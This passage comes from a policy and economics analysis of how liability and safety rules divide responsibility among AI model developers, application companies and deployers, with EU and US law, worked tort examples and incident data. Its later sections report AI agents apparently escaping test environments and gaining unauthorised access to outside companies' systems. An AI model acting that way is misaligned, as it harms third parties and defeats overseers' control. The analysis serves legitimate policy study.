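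The rules also leave a gap around the systemic-risk threshold. If a company adds 2.5 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 8 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the Act's threshold for presumed systemic risk. But the addition is only 31% of the original, so the company doesn't become the provider under the one-third test, and the original developer never trained a model that large. The Commission could still step in, because the test is only indicative, but it would first have to learn that the model existed.

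### How the rules go wrong

A threshold based on computation exempts nearly every modifier from the duties on models. The Commission accepts this, and its guidelines call the test "primarily forward-looking" because few modifications meet it now. The Commission argues that small changes rarely alter a model much. That is plausible for a model's general abilities but less so for its safety, because later training can weaken a model's safeguards and a regulator can learn little about whether it has from the number of operations used. The medical software company in the example might owe product duties under the Act from August 2028, but these would cover its notes software and not the altered model's other abilities.

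Leaving all responsibility with the original developer can make it answerable for changes it cannot control. SB 1047 would have kept developers responsible for many copies of their models that other companies had fine-tuned. This is reasonable when customers fine-tune through an API, because the developer keeps the weights and can monitor the work, but a developer that has published its weights no longer controls them. The Commission's guidelines suggest that control of the weights may help determine who counts as the modifier.

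New York has partly answered this question. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's memo on the original act, which describes changes she had agreed with legislators. Under those changes, a developer that reports an incident involving a model modified by an unaffiliated company may describe the limits of its own knowledge. This is fair to the developer, but the report might then contain very little, and the company that modified the model would not have to supply the missing information.

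Rules that shift responsibility to a modifier can also make two companies do the same work. After a large enough modification, both the modifier and the original developer may have to comply with the EU's model rules, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A company that heavily retrained a model with systemic risk would have to test whether it could help with weapons or cyberattacks, even though the developer had already tested the original for this. Some of this work is worth repeating because the model may have changed. The guidelines limit the modifier's paperwork to its own changes but set no similar limit for its risk tests.

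The rule for high-risk products is better targeted because it depends on what a change does to the product, but it is much harder to apply. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) works through several difficult cases. CERRE is a think tank whose members, including Apple and Microsoft, supported the work and would gain from narrow duties, but the examples are sound regardless.

In one example, a hospital connects AI systems from different vendors. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how easily an alarm goes off on the ward. The first vendor improves its system in a way it had declared in advance, so the change probably does not count as substantial. But the risk scores now mean something slightly different, and the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system.

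In another case, HR staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates, then rank them by hand. If this counts as changing the assistant's purpose, many employers will become providers of high-risk systems without realising it. If it doesn't, an employer could let a general chatbot shape its hiring without taking on any of a provider's duties.

CERRE also considers a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model inside its product with a newer one, much as Elation Health did with its summaries. Whether this is a substantial modification may depend on whether the vendor's first assessment anticipated such updates. A vendor can therefore pay for a broad assessment at the start, which leaves room for later changes, or get a narrow one and leave more of the reassessment to whoever changes the product. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidance on these questions.

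### What open-weight developers owe

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot see who modifies the model and cannot take it back. The AI Act nevertheless exempts developers of free, open-source models from its two documentation duties and, if they are based outside the EU, from having to appoint a representative there. Neither exemption applies to models with systemic risk.

The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A developer loses the exemption if it allows only research use, charges commercial users, or requires a further licence once a product has many users. The same applies if it makes the model available only on its own website and shows adverts there. The licence may still forbid uses that would seriously threaten public safety, as long as the restrictions are proportionate.

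The Act's reasoning is that a model is already transparent if its weights, design and instructions are public. This is partly true, because a medical software company can run any test it likes on a model it has downloaded. But the developer no longer has to document how it trained and tested the model, and nobody can read that from the weights. The Commission keeps the copyright duties for a similar reason, since publishing a model reveals little about its training data.

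SB 53's reporting rules make no exception for open weights. The law treats making a model available for copying or modification as deployment, so a frontier developer that publishes a model's weights must also publish a report. The rules don't cover smaller open models, which fall below the threshold of 10^26 training operations.

If a developer clearly rules out distribution and use of its model in the EU, but another company builds the model into a product there anyway, the Commission treats that second company as the model's provider. The company might be a small firm that downloaded the weights and knows nothing about how the model was trained. The open-source exemption probably wouldn't help it, because a licence that excludes the EU doesn't let everyone use the model freely.

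### Free models and the incentive models

Neither economic model was designed for a developer that gives its model away. In Laufer and colleagues' two-company game, giving the model away means setting the developer's share of revenue to zero. The developer then gains nothing from safety work and does none, whether or not there is a rule. The application company keeps all the revenue and, in the basic case, brings the product to 0.50 by itself, the same level as before.

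A downstream floor of 0.40 can't backfire here, because the developer has no safety work left to cut. A floor of 0.80 makes the product safer but reduces the application company's profit from 0.25 to 0.16. In Tsoy's model, a developer that charges no access fee can't recover the cost of safety data, so it buys none. Each application company in the worked case would then have to buy 10 data points instead of 6 to reach the same target.

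This apparent support for downstream rules depends on assuming that the developer cares only about fees. Developers of free models may do safety work to protect their reputation, sell hosted versions or satisfy their own government, and the economic models include none of these motives.

The economic models' predictions about an upstream safety floor would be even less accurate here. In both, a developer that loses money under a rule withdraws and its product disappears. But a developer that has already published its weights can't withdraw them, and one based abroad with no local sales may have little to fear from a fine. A regulator can then easily reach only the companies that use or host the model.

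### The House chairs' report

On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, proposed rules for American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes the results of their seven-month inquiry into this use. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash runs several families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot AI.

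*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), a column in the national security publication Lawfare, cites the report's finding that 60% of American token requests through OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to different models. Its customers may not be typical, and the figure leaves out companies that run models on their own machines. Price is a large part of the appeal, since American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API.

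The chairs want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. These rules would apply to buyers and would depend on where a model comes from rather than how it performs in tests.

A ban based on origin needs its own rule for modified models. Anysphere, an American company, sells its own model built on a Chinese base. Legislators would have to decide how much further training, if any, makes such a model American. The EU's one-third test would provide a threshold, but if the worry is a flaw hidden in the base model, no amount of extra computation guarantees its removal. Buyers may also not know a model's origin. Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, reports that Anysphere disclosed the Chinese base only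 after releasing its model.

Uren finds the section on security risks "a bit handwavy". The chairs warn that ordinary evaluations might miss a problem in a Chinese model, and Uren replies that this is probably true of any AI system. DoorDash told the committees that it treats all model output as untrusted, checks the files it downloads and uses several overlapping safeguards. This is a good reason not to assume that American companies are careless, although a small software company may not have the staff to do the same.

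The two sides disagree less about the remedy. Uren wants the United States to support its own open-weight models and praises the chairs for recommending this. Uren argues that companies without a good domestic alternative will keep choosing Chinese models. In a July letter released by the House Committee on Homeland Security, the chairs had conceded that Chinese models can offer lower costs, more customisation and less dependence on a few suppliers.

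This supports a16z's argument that regulation could discourage American developers from publishing their weights and push users towards Chinese models, whose developers are largely beyond American regulators' reach. The argument is much weaker against a duty on the companies that use the models, because a requirement to take precautions like DoorDash's would apply whether the model came from Alibaba or an American laboratory.

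## Liability as an alternative to safety rules

How well a safety floor works depends on the level officials choose. Liability doesn't require them to choose one, because a company that must pay for harm can compare the cost of each precaution with the damages it would avoid. If a medical software company expects to pay $2 million a year in claims over wrong drug names, and a $500,000 test would halve that amount, it has reason to buy the test even if no regulator requires it.

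Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared liability with safety rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He asked who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Liability has two advantages: companies usually know their products better than officials do, and courts act only after an accident, while regulators have to supervise everyone. But a company that can't pay for the harm, or whose victims will probably never sue, has too little reason to be careful, and a safety rule then works better. Shavell concluded that the two often work best together.

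Developers of general-purpose AI know far more about their models than any regulator, which favors liability over safety rules. But liability is a weaker deterrent when a catastrophe could cost more than the largest developer owns, or when victims may never learn of the error that harmed them, such as a mistake in a patient's AI-generated medical summary.

### The cheapest avoider and the careful company

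Much of the economics of accident law began with Guido Calabresi. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. The loss should therefore fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can avoid the accident at the lowest cost. If nobody can identify that party, he thought the loss should fall on whoever can most easily pay others to behave more safely. In the medical chain, this points to the software company, which deals with both the model developer and the hospital. The patient usually has no contract with the developer or the software company.

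The law can make a company pay for harm in two main ways. Under negligence, the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is careless if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Under strict liability, the company pays for harm from a defect even if it was careful.

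Negligence and strict liability can lead companies to take the same precautions, but Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) shows that the two rules differ in how much of a risky product they lead companies to sell. Under negligence, a careful company pays nothing for accidents that still happen, however much it sells. Under strict liability it pays for those accidents too, so it has a reason to keep the product out of settings where accidents are common.

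### Two companies and a 100-unit harm

Suppose a wrong drug name in a summary would cause harm worth 100 units. If neither the model developer nor the software company takes care, the chance of harm is 30%. Each company's care cuts that chance by 10 percentage points, which prevents 10 units of expected harm. Care costs the developer 7 units and the software company 4, so both precautions are worth taking. If both companies take care, the combined cost of care and expected harm is 21 units, compared with 30 if neither does.

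| Who pays for the harm | Developer takes care? | Software company takes care? | Care plus expected harm | Expected loss left with patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software company pays all of it | No | Yes | 24 | 0 |
| Each company pays half | No | Yes | 24 | 0 |
| Only careless companies pay | Yes | Yes | 21 | 10 |

When the software company pays everything, it spends 4 to save 10. The developer saves nothing by taking care, so it doesn't.

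An equal split leads to the same precautions, though it looks fairer. Each company's care saves it only 5, so the software company takes care but the developer does not. No fixed split would lead both to take care, because the developer would have to bear at least 70% of the loss and the software company at least 40%, a total of 110%.

The third rule makes a careless company pay the whole loss, or half if both were careless. If the software company takes care and the developer doesn't, the developer faces a 20% chance of paying 100, so it would rather spend 7 on care. The software company reasons in the same way, so both take care, and patients bear the losses from accidents that still happen. In *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (1980), William Landes and Richard Posner distinguished cases like this from "alternative care", in which one party's precaution is enough and the law should put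 the whole loss on the party that can take it more cheaply. Medical notes probably involve both kinds of case, because a software company's check may catch some errors that the developer could have prevented, but not others.

The fault rule depends on proving that the developer was careless. If the developer expects a court to discover its carelessness only one time in four, its expected payment falls from 20 to 5, and it stops taking care. This worry is realistic, since Fox and colleagues could not even get a version number for the notes products they tested.

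A combined rule would protect patients as well. The software company compensates the patient whatever caused the harm, and recovers the money from the developer if it can prove that the developer was careless. Both companies then take care, as long as that proof is available.

### When a company cannot pay

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) shows that a company may also take too little care if it can't pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose the software company is liable for the whole loss but owns only 20 units. Taking care costs 4 and lowers the chance of an accident from 30% to 20%, but it reduces the company's expected payment by only 2, from 6 to 4. The company therefore won't take care, and after an accident the patient receives only a fifth of the loss.

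Small application companies often cannot pay for all the harm they cause, and no developer could do so after a catastrophe. A developer worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion of damage could pay at most a tenth of it.

Compulsory insurance is one answer. If the law required the software company to insure against the full 100 units, an insurer that could check its precautions would charge a premium of about 30 without care and 20 with it. Care would again save 10 and cost 4. An insurer that couldn't check would have to charge the same either way, so the company would have no more reason to take care than before, although patients would still be compensated. Compulsory insurance therefore makes companies safer only if insurers inspect their precautions. Car insurers can price risk from millions of past accidents, but insurers have little comparable evidence on AI, and past claims may be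 a poor guide to a new model.

Insurers are unlikely to cover catastrophic losses in the trillions. American nuclear law has had a partial solution since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, but the law caps their total liability, which weakens their incentives to prevent the worst accidents. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become uninsurable disasters. Companies would then pay for part of the catastrophic risk while they could still afford it. But a court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen, and estimates could differ enormously.

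Strict liability without affordable insurance could also discourage useful products. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that the scale of the liability would deter the use of AI agents if deployers had no practical way to manage or insure it. The paper promotes its own system for registering agents as part of the solution, which is a reason to treat its warning with some caution. Still, a hospital would have good reason to hesitate over a product whose risks no insurer would cover.

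### Bills that make developers pay

The fullest liability proposal in the U.S. Congress is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on September 29, 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law. The bill was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview*.

A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. It would also be strictly liable if it sold a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. A plaintiff alleging a defective design would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative existed. But a court could infer a defect from the accident itself if defects ordinarily cause accidents of that kind and other causes did not fully explain it. This would help an injured patient who can't find out what went wrong inside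 a model.

Under the bill, liability would work alongside safety rules. A product that broke a safety regulation would count as defective with respect to the risk the regulation addresses. Complying would count in the company's favour but would not be a complete defence, so the company would still have reason to do more than a weak regulation required.

In the medical chain, the company that made the base model and the company that made the notes product would both be developers. The hospital would be a deployer, liable only if it intentionally misused the product or made a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated and that altered the product's purpose or design. Fine-tuning that a model developer invites its customers to do would therefore not count, however much computation it took, whereas the European threshold for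 modified models depends on computation.

If the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the patient could claim from the deployer instead. A hospital that bought from a financially weak startup could end up paying for the startup's mistakes, which gives it a reason to ask about insurance before signing. If the developer were in the case and able to pay, and the hospital had not modified or misused the product, the court would have to dismiss the hospital on request. A hospital that gave its doctors no time to read the summaries might therefore escape this kind of claim completely, and ordinary malpractice law would have to supply the incentive for human review.

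The bill would also cover harm that happened before its enactment, if the victim sued afterwards. That would help victims, but it couldn't change which precautions companies had already taken.

Other bills would make smaller changes. One, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents liable for hacking, in civil and criminal law, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes the plan as covering agents that companies design or deploy recklessly. Recklessness is harder to prove than carelessness, so a developer could skip some worthwhile precautions without risking liability. A House Democrat published a draft on October 7, 2026, that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to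 Grande (2026) in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, a state bill, would divide liability between developers and deployers much as the AI LEAD Act does.

The RISE Act goes the other way, shielding developers from lawsuits when professionals use their products.

### Europe's product liability rules

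The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and expressly covers software, including AI. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write it into national law. Many will miss the deadline or come close to missing it. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that in June only Hungary had adopted its law and ten other countries had published drafts. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had published no draft by December 4, although its government said it would meet the deadline. Until a country passes its law, a patient there generally can't sue a private company directly under the directive.

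The directive also makes component makers strictly liable, so if a defect in the developer's model makes the notes product defective, an injured patient can claim the whole loss from either company. Mondaq's *Who's Liable Now?* says the purpose is to ensure that consumers can always find at least one accountable party. The developer can defend itself by showing that the fault lay in the design of the software company's product. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer.

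Several provisions make it easier for claimants to prove their case. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if a company refuses. Manufacturers also cannot defend themselves by arguing that a defect appeared after sale if it came from a software update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, that was within their control. A developer that serves its model through an API controls every update, so this defence would rarely help it.

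Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product may still be liable. A software company that chose an exempt open-source model might therefore have nobody upstream to share a loss with. This gives it a reason to test the model more carefully, or to pay for one whose developer can be sued.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company whose systems an AI agent had hacked could not. Claims are limited to certain kinds of damage, such as injury, damaged property or lost personal data. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, so a notes product already on sale stays under the old rules unless a later update or modification brings it under the new ones.

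The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made claims based on fault easier to prove, partly by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. The Commission withdrew it in the second half of 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). Strict liability never depended on the directive. The withdrawal most hurts people whose harm falls outside the product rules, such as a rejected job applicant, and patients who claim that a hospital used the software carelessly. They still rely on national law.

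On October 8, 2026, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, opened a consultation on treating software and AI as products under strict liability. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) argues that India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 already seems broad enough to reach everyone in an AI supply chain. But the Act excludes free services and has no method for dividing the loss among those responsible. In the paper's example, a hospital tool mistakes a cancer for a benign growth, and the maker of the algorithm, the device company, the hospital and the supplier of the training images might all share the blame.

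### Shields for catastrophes

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), a bill considered by Illinois legislators, would have protected the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" that it had not caused intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer also had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a short report at release. The bill defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, through weapons of mass destruction or criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

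The leading developers could easily have met these conditions. A company with a similar protocol could qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's Code of Practice, which most of the best-known American developers have signed. The protocol only had to describe "whether and how" the developer would use outside assessors, so a developer could comply by saying that it used none.

The threshold also meant that a merely careless developer could have faced claims for 99 deaths but none for 100. Accident law is supposed to make a company more careful as the possible harm grows, but the shield would have done the opposite where precautions matter most. The best defence of the shield is that the threat of damages adds little because no developer could pay for such a disaster, but this is weak for harms just above the threshold, since a company with tens of billions in revenue could pay $1 billion.

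The shield covered only developers. An application company whose product helped cause the disaster could still have faced the claims, with far less money to pay them.

OpenAI supported SB 3444, which Cutinello described in The Daily Line as the company's initiative. Anthropic opposed it, saying that transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. Anthropic testified for a rival bill that would require independent audits. SB 3444 never reached a vote of the full Senate. On May 22 it went back to the committee that assigns bills, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The audit requirement became law in July through the separate act that Governor Pritzker signed.

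### Claims against AI companies in court

Courts are applying existing law to AI. One question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was whether a claim against an application company could also be brought against its supplier. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, alleging that the service's design had contributed to his death. She also sued Google, where the company's founders had previously worked, alleging that Google had supplied technology for the chatbot and helped integrate it.

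In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway in Florida let most of the claims proceed, including those against Google. Under Florida law, the maker of a non-defective component can be liable if it substantially took part in integrating the component into a product and the integration made the product defective. The judge found that Garcia's allegations, if proven, would meet this test. She also declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Google was responsible.

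Under this test, a developer that only sells API access on standard terms would be harder to hold liable than one whose engineers help a hospital supplier adapt the model. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to help its customers less, even when that help would make their products safer. Liability for defects in the component itself, as in the EU directive, creates less of this problem.

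A different theory treats an AI vendor as its customer's agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that hiring software discriminated against him, and in July 2024 a federal judge in California let him pursue the theory that the vendor had acted as the employers' agent. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, describes the vendor as having been "held liable", but the ruling only allowed the claim to continue. Hilbert is right that courts have been reluctant to dismiss claims against AI companies early. He proposes tracing the human decisions behind an output, from training to use, and dividing responsibility by how specific and foreseeable each party's decisions were. He acknowledges that the division becomes difficult when many people build one system. As the worked example shows, even a fair division of a fixed loss may give one company too little reason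 to take care.

*People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* concerns events inside a developer, before any application company was involved. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, about 700 agents took part in the attack and OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

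An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singles the company out over a challenge every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident.

The state is suing under two broad laws, one against unfair and deceptive business practices and one against public nuisances, which covers conduct that endangers a community. It wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI, though a court might count violations differently and reach a much larger total. More importantly, the state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and wants the court to order changes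 to how the company works. Such an order would resemble a safety rule that a judge writes for one company after an accident.

The deception claim would also give developers more reason to keep the promises in their published safety plans. But like the state fines, it could lead them to promise less.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over ChatGPT's alleged harm to its users. The suit's ten counts include negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land (2026). By November, at least eight states had sued over such harms. If these cases reach judgment, they may show whether courts treat a general-purpose chatbot as a defective product, which would matter to companies that build on one.

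### Moving the loss back by contract

A court decides who pays the victim, but a contract between companies can decide who bears the loss in the end. In an indemnity clause, one company promises to cover another's losses from certain claims. A limitation clause caps what one company can recover from the other. Neither clause binds an injured patient who never agreed to it.

Contracts can correct a badly placed duty. Suppose that, in the worked example, the law makes the software company pay for all the harm. Care by the developer would cost the developer 7 and save the software company 10. The software company could pay the developer 8 to take care, and both would be better off. This is the reasoning behind Calabresi's advice to put the loss on a party that can bargain with the others. But the software company needs a way to check that the developer took care.

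A contract can also undo a good liability rule. Suppose the law makes only careless companies pay damages, but the developer's standard terms require the software company to cover any damages the developer owes. The developer then loses no money by being careless, so it takes no care. A large customer might refuse these terms or ask for a lower price.

The effect of the promise depends partly on how much money the software company has. If it has only 20 units, it can cover only a fifth of the loss, and a careless developer would still face a 20% chance of paying the other 80. That is an expected payment of 16, more than the 7 that care would cost, so the developer would still take care. If the software company bought enough insurance to keep its promise in full, the developer would lose this incentive unless the insurer also checked the developer.

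American courts generally enforce clearly worded indemnities between businesses, but they usually refuse to enforce them for intentional wrongdoing, and many also refuse for gross negligence. Some legislation goes further. SB 1047 would have voided terms that moved liability for a violation onto a customer in exchange for access, and Colorado's new law does the same for liability for discrimination. The AI LEAD Act would bar developers from unreasonably limiting liability for harm in their contracts with deployers. It would also let a deployer that had to pay in the developer's place recover its losses, including lawyers' fees. The bill leaves unclear whether a clause that makes the deployer reimburse the developer would count as limiting liability, since the victim could still collect from the developer.

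Under the EU directive, no contract can reduce what a company owes an injured person, but companies can usually still decide between themselves who bears the cost. The directive expressly allows a very small or small company that made a defective software component to agree with the manufacturer using the component that the manufacturer will not seek reimbursement. Large model developers can't use this provision, although they may have enough bargaining power to get similar terms where national law allows it.

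Contracts can also cover access to information. Matheson advises makers of medical products to settle who can change each safety-critical digital element, who reviews its performance and who decides when to act, and to secure the information they would need to investigate a problem. For the software company, a right to the model's version history and test results might be worth more than an indemnity, because without that evidence it could struggle to prove that the developer caused the loss.

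## Incidents, contracts and the premises of the models

The economic models' predictions about safety rules depend on their assumptions. Laufer and colleagues, like Tsoy, assume that one company trains the AI model and another sells the product built on it, that harm reaches people through that product, and that buyers reward safety. Incident records and recent events at the largest developers only partly support these assumptions.

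### When one company has both roles

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from press reports. In almost 45% of them, the database lists the same organisation as the system's developer and deployer. Typical cases involve Tesla crashes and the ranking systems of social networks, so the share may be different for products built on general-purpose models.

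In the two-company game, merging the companies removes the risk that a safety floor will backfire. With every cost and revenue figure set to 1, a company that both trains the model and sells the product does 0.5 units of safety work at each stage. The product reaches a safety level of 1 with no rule, compared with 0.50 when two companies split the revenue evenly. The merged company keeps all the revenue from extra safety and has no partner to leave the work to, so a floor below 1 changes nothing.

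Many developers, such as OpenAI, are in between. The table extends the two-company game to this case, which Laufer and colleagues did not study. The developer has its own product. A partner builds a second product on the same model for different customers and gives the developer half the revenue. The rule applies to both products.

| Floor on each product | Safety of the model | Developer's own product | Partner's product | Developer's profit |
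|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 1.10 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.05 |

Without a safety floor, the developer works harder on the model than it would for the partner alone, because its own customers pay for the improvement too. A floor of 0.90 guarantees that the partner will bring its product up to that level whatever the developer does. The developer then cuts its work on the model from 0.75 to 0.50, and both products become less safe. The same happens for floors between 0.875 and 1.

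A floor of 1.10 makes the partner's product safer but the developer's own product less safe. Both products comply, so a regulator that only checked compliance would miss the decline. When the developer owns a product, the partner's product loses at most an eighth of its safety instead of a quarter, but the developer's own product can lose a fifth.

### Finding the company behind an incident

In a larger study, *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tried to identify each company's position in the supply chain. They combined three public databases into a set of 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. They then used a language model to identify, from each incident's record and linked articles, the system's deployer, its provider (the company that sold it under its own name) and the supplier of the component that failed. They repeated part of the work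 with a second model.

The researchers checked whether companies had warned investors about the kind of harm that later occurred. They kept the 1,901 incidents in which a provider or deployer had filed reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission both before and after the event. Companies had warned investors in 58% of incidents where they only provided the system, 38% where they provided and deployed it, and 24% where they only deployed it.

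These figures suggest that companies that only use AI pay less attention to its risks, or consider them too small to interest investors. Tesla probably accounts for part of the difference. It had warned of the relevant risk in 93% of its incidents, and it is often only the provider because the study does not count private drivers as deployers.

Counting component suppliers as well added only 53 incidents. That doesn't mean base models rarely cause harm, because the 53 include only cases that entered the sample through a listed company's role as a supplier, and the sample leaves out private companies. OpenAI alone is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, Google's parent.

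The coding is also least certain for deployers, the category a regulator would most want to rely on. Agreement between the two language models was 0.86 to 0.92 for providers but only 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Sources also differ on who counts as a deployer. When hackers tricked Meta's support chatbot into handing over Instagram accounts, the AI Incident Database listed both Meta and the hackers as deployers, while the study counted only Meta.

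Of the 3,828 incidents of malicious use in the full collection, 1,706 have no identified provider or deployer. A duty on either would be difficult to enforce in those cases. In the sample studied by Richards and colleagues, deepfakes made up 80% of the incidents where neither the developer nor the deployer was known.

All these databases depend on the press, which is more likely to cover surprising harms and famous companies. An unnoticed error in a medical summary would not appear in them. The databases also don't record how many people used each product without harm, so they can't show whether merged companies are safer.

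Engineers' own fault reports are less exposed to this bias. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) examined 150 failures in products that combine a language model with other software, and recorded where each one started:

- 38 in retrieval, the search for documents to give the model
- 31 in generation, when the model writes its answer
- 29 in outside tools that the model used
- 28 in the software that decides which step comes next
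- 24 in the connections between components

About four-fifths of the 150 cases therefore began outside the model's own answer, mostly in parts that an application company chooses and assembles. The company was also partly responsible for some of the 31 generation failures. In 12 cases, the model invented something after receiving cluttered material.

This weakens the two-company game's assumption that safety work by the developer can replace the same amount of work by the application company. If the medical software retrieves the wrong patient's record, a more accurate model will still summarise the wrong record. But 97 of the reports came from open-source projects that make tools for assembling such products. Programmers report faults in the tools there, so the collection probably understates faults in base models.

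### Harm before a product exists

Some of the most serious recent incidents did not involve a product. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July intrusion into Hugging Face's systems mainly to a research model that only OpenAI's staff used. Anthropic then reviewed its own security tests and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had reached the systems of three real companies during a test.

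No application company or hospital could have prevented these incidents, so a duty on either would not have helped. In the economic models, a developer also has no reason to keep its tests contained, because its reward for safety comes from selling a product. A rule requiring containment could not backfire in either model, because the developer would have no existing containment work to cut. Real developers have other reasons to be careful, such as lawsuits and their reputation with customers, but these mostly take effect after something has gone wrong.

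The European Commission may soon test whether the AI Act covers such events. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. In October the Commission had asked them for details, including whether the incidents had affected organisations in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

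The main legal obstacle is Article 2 of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built on concepts such as placing something on the market. On this reading, it would not cover a laboratory accident involving a model that nobody could buy. A company could also argue that it never meant to test the model in the real world.

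Commission officials have given two different answers:

- The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies for a model's whole life, from the start of its main training run until its retirement.
- A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but the Act would become applicable if a model got out and affected the EU market.

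The two readings create different incentives. Under the first, regulators could demand better containment before a model escaped. Under the second, the Act would work more like liability. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue estimates a 2% chance each year that a model will escape and affect the EU. The maximum fine is $300 million, so the expected fine is at most $6 million a year. The fine would give the developer no reason to spend more than that on containment, even though the harm could be much larger than the fine.

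People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is stronger against companies that already sell advanced models in the EU and have a duty to manage their risks than against a laboratory that has released nothing.

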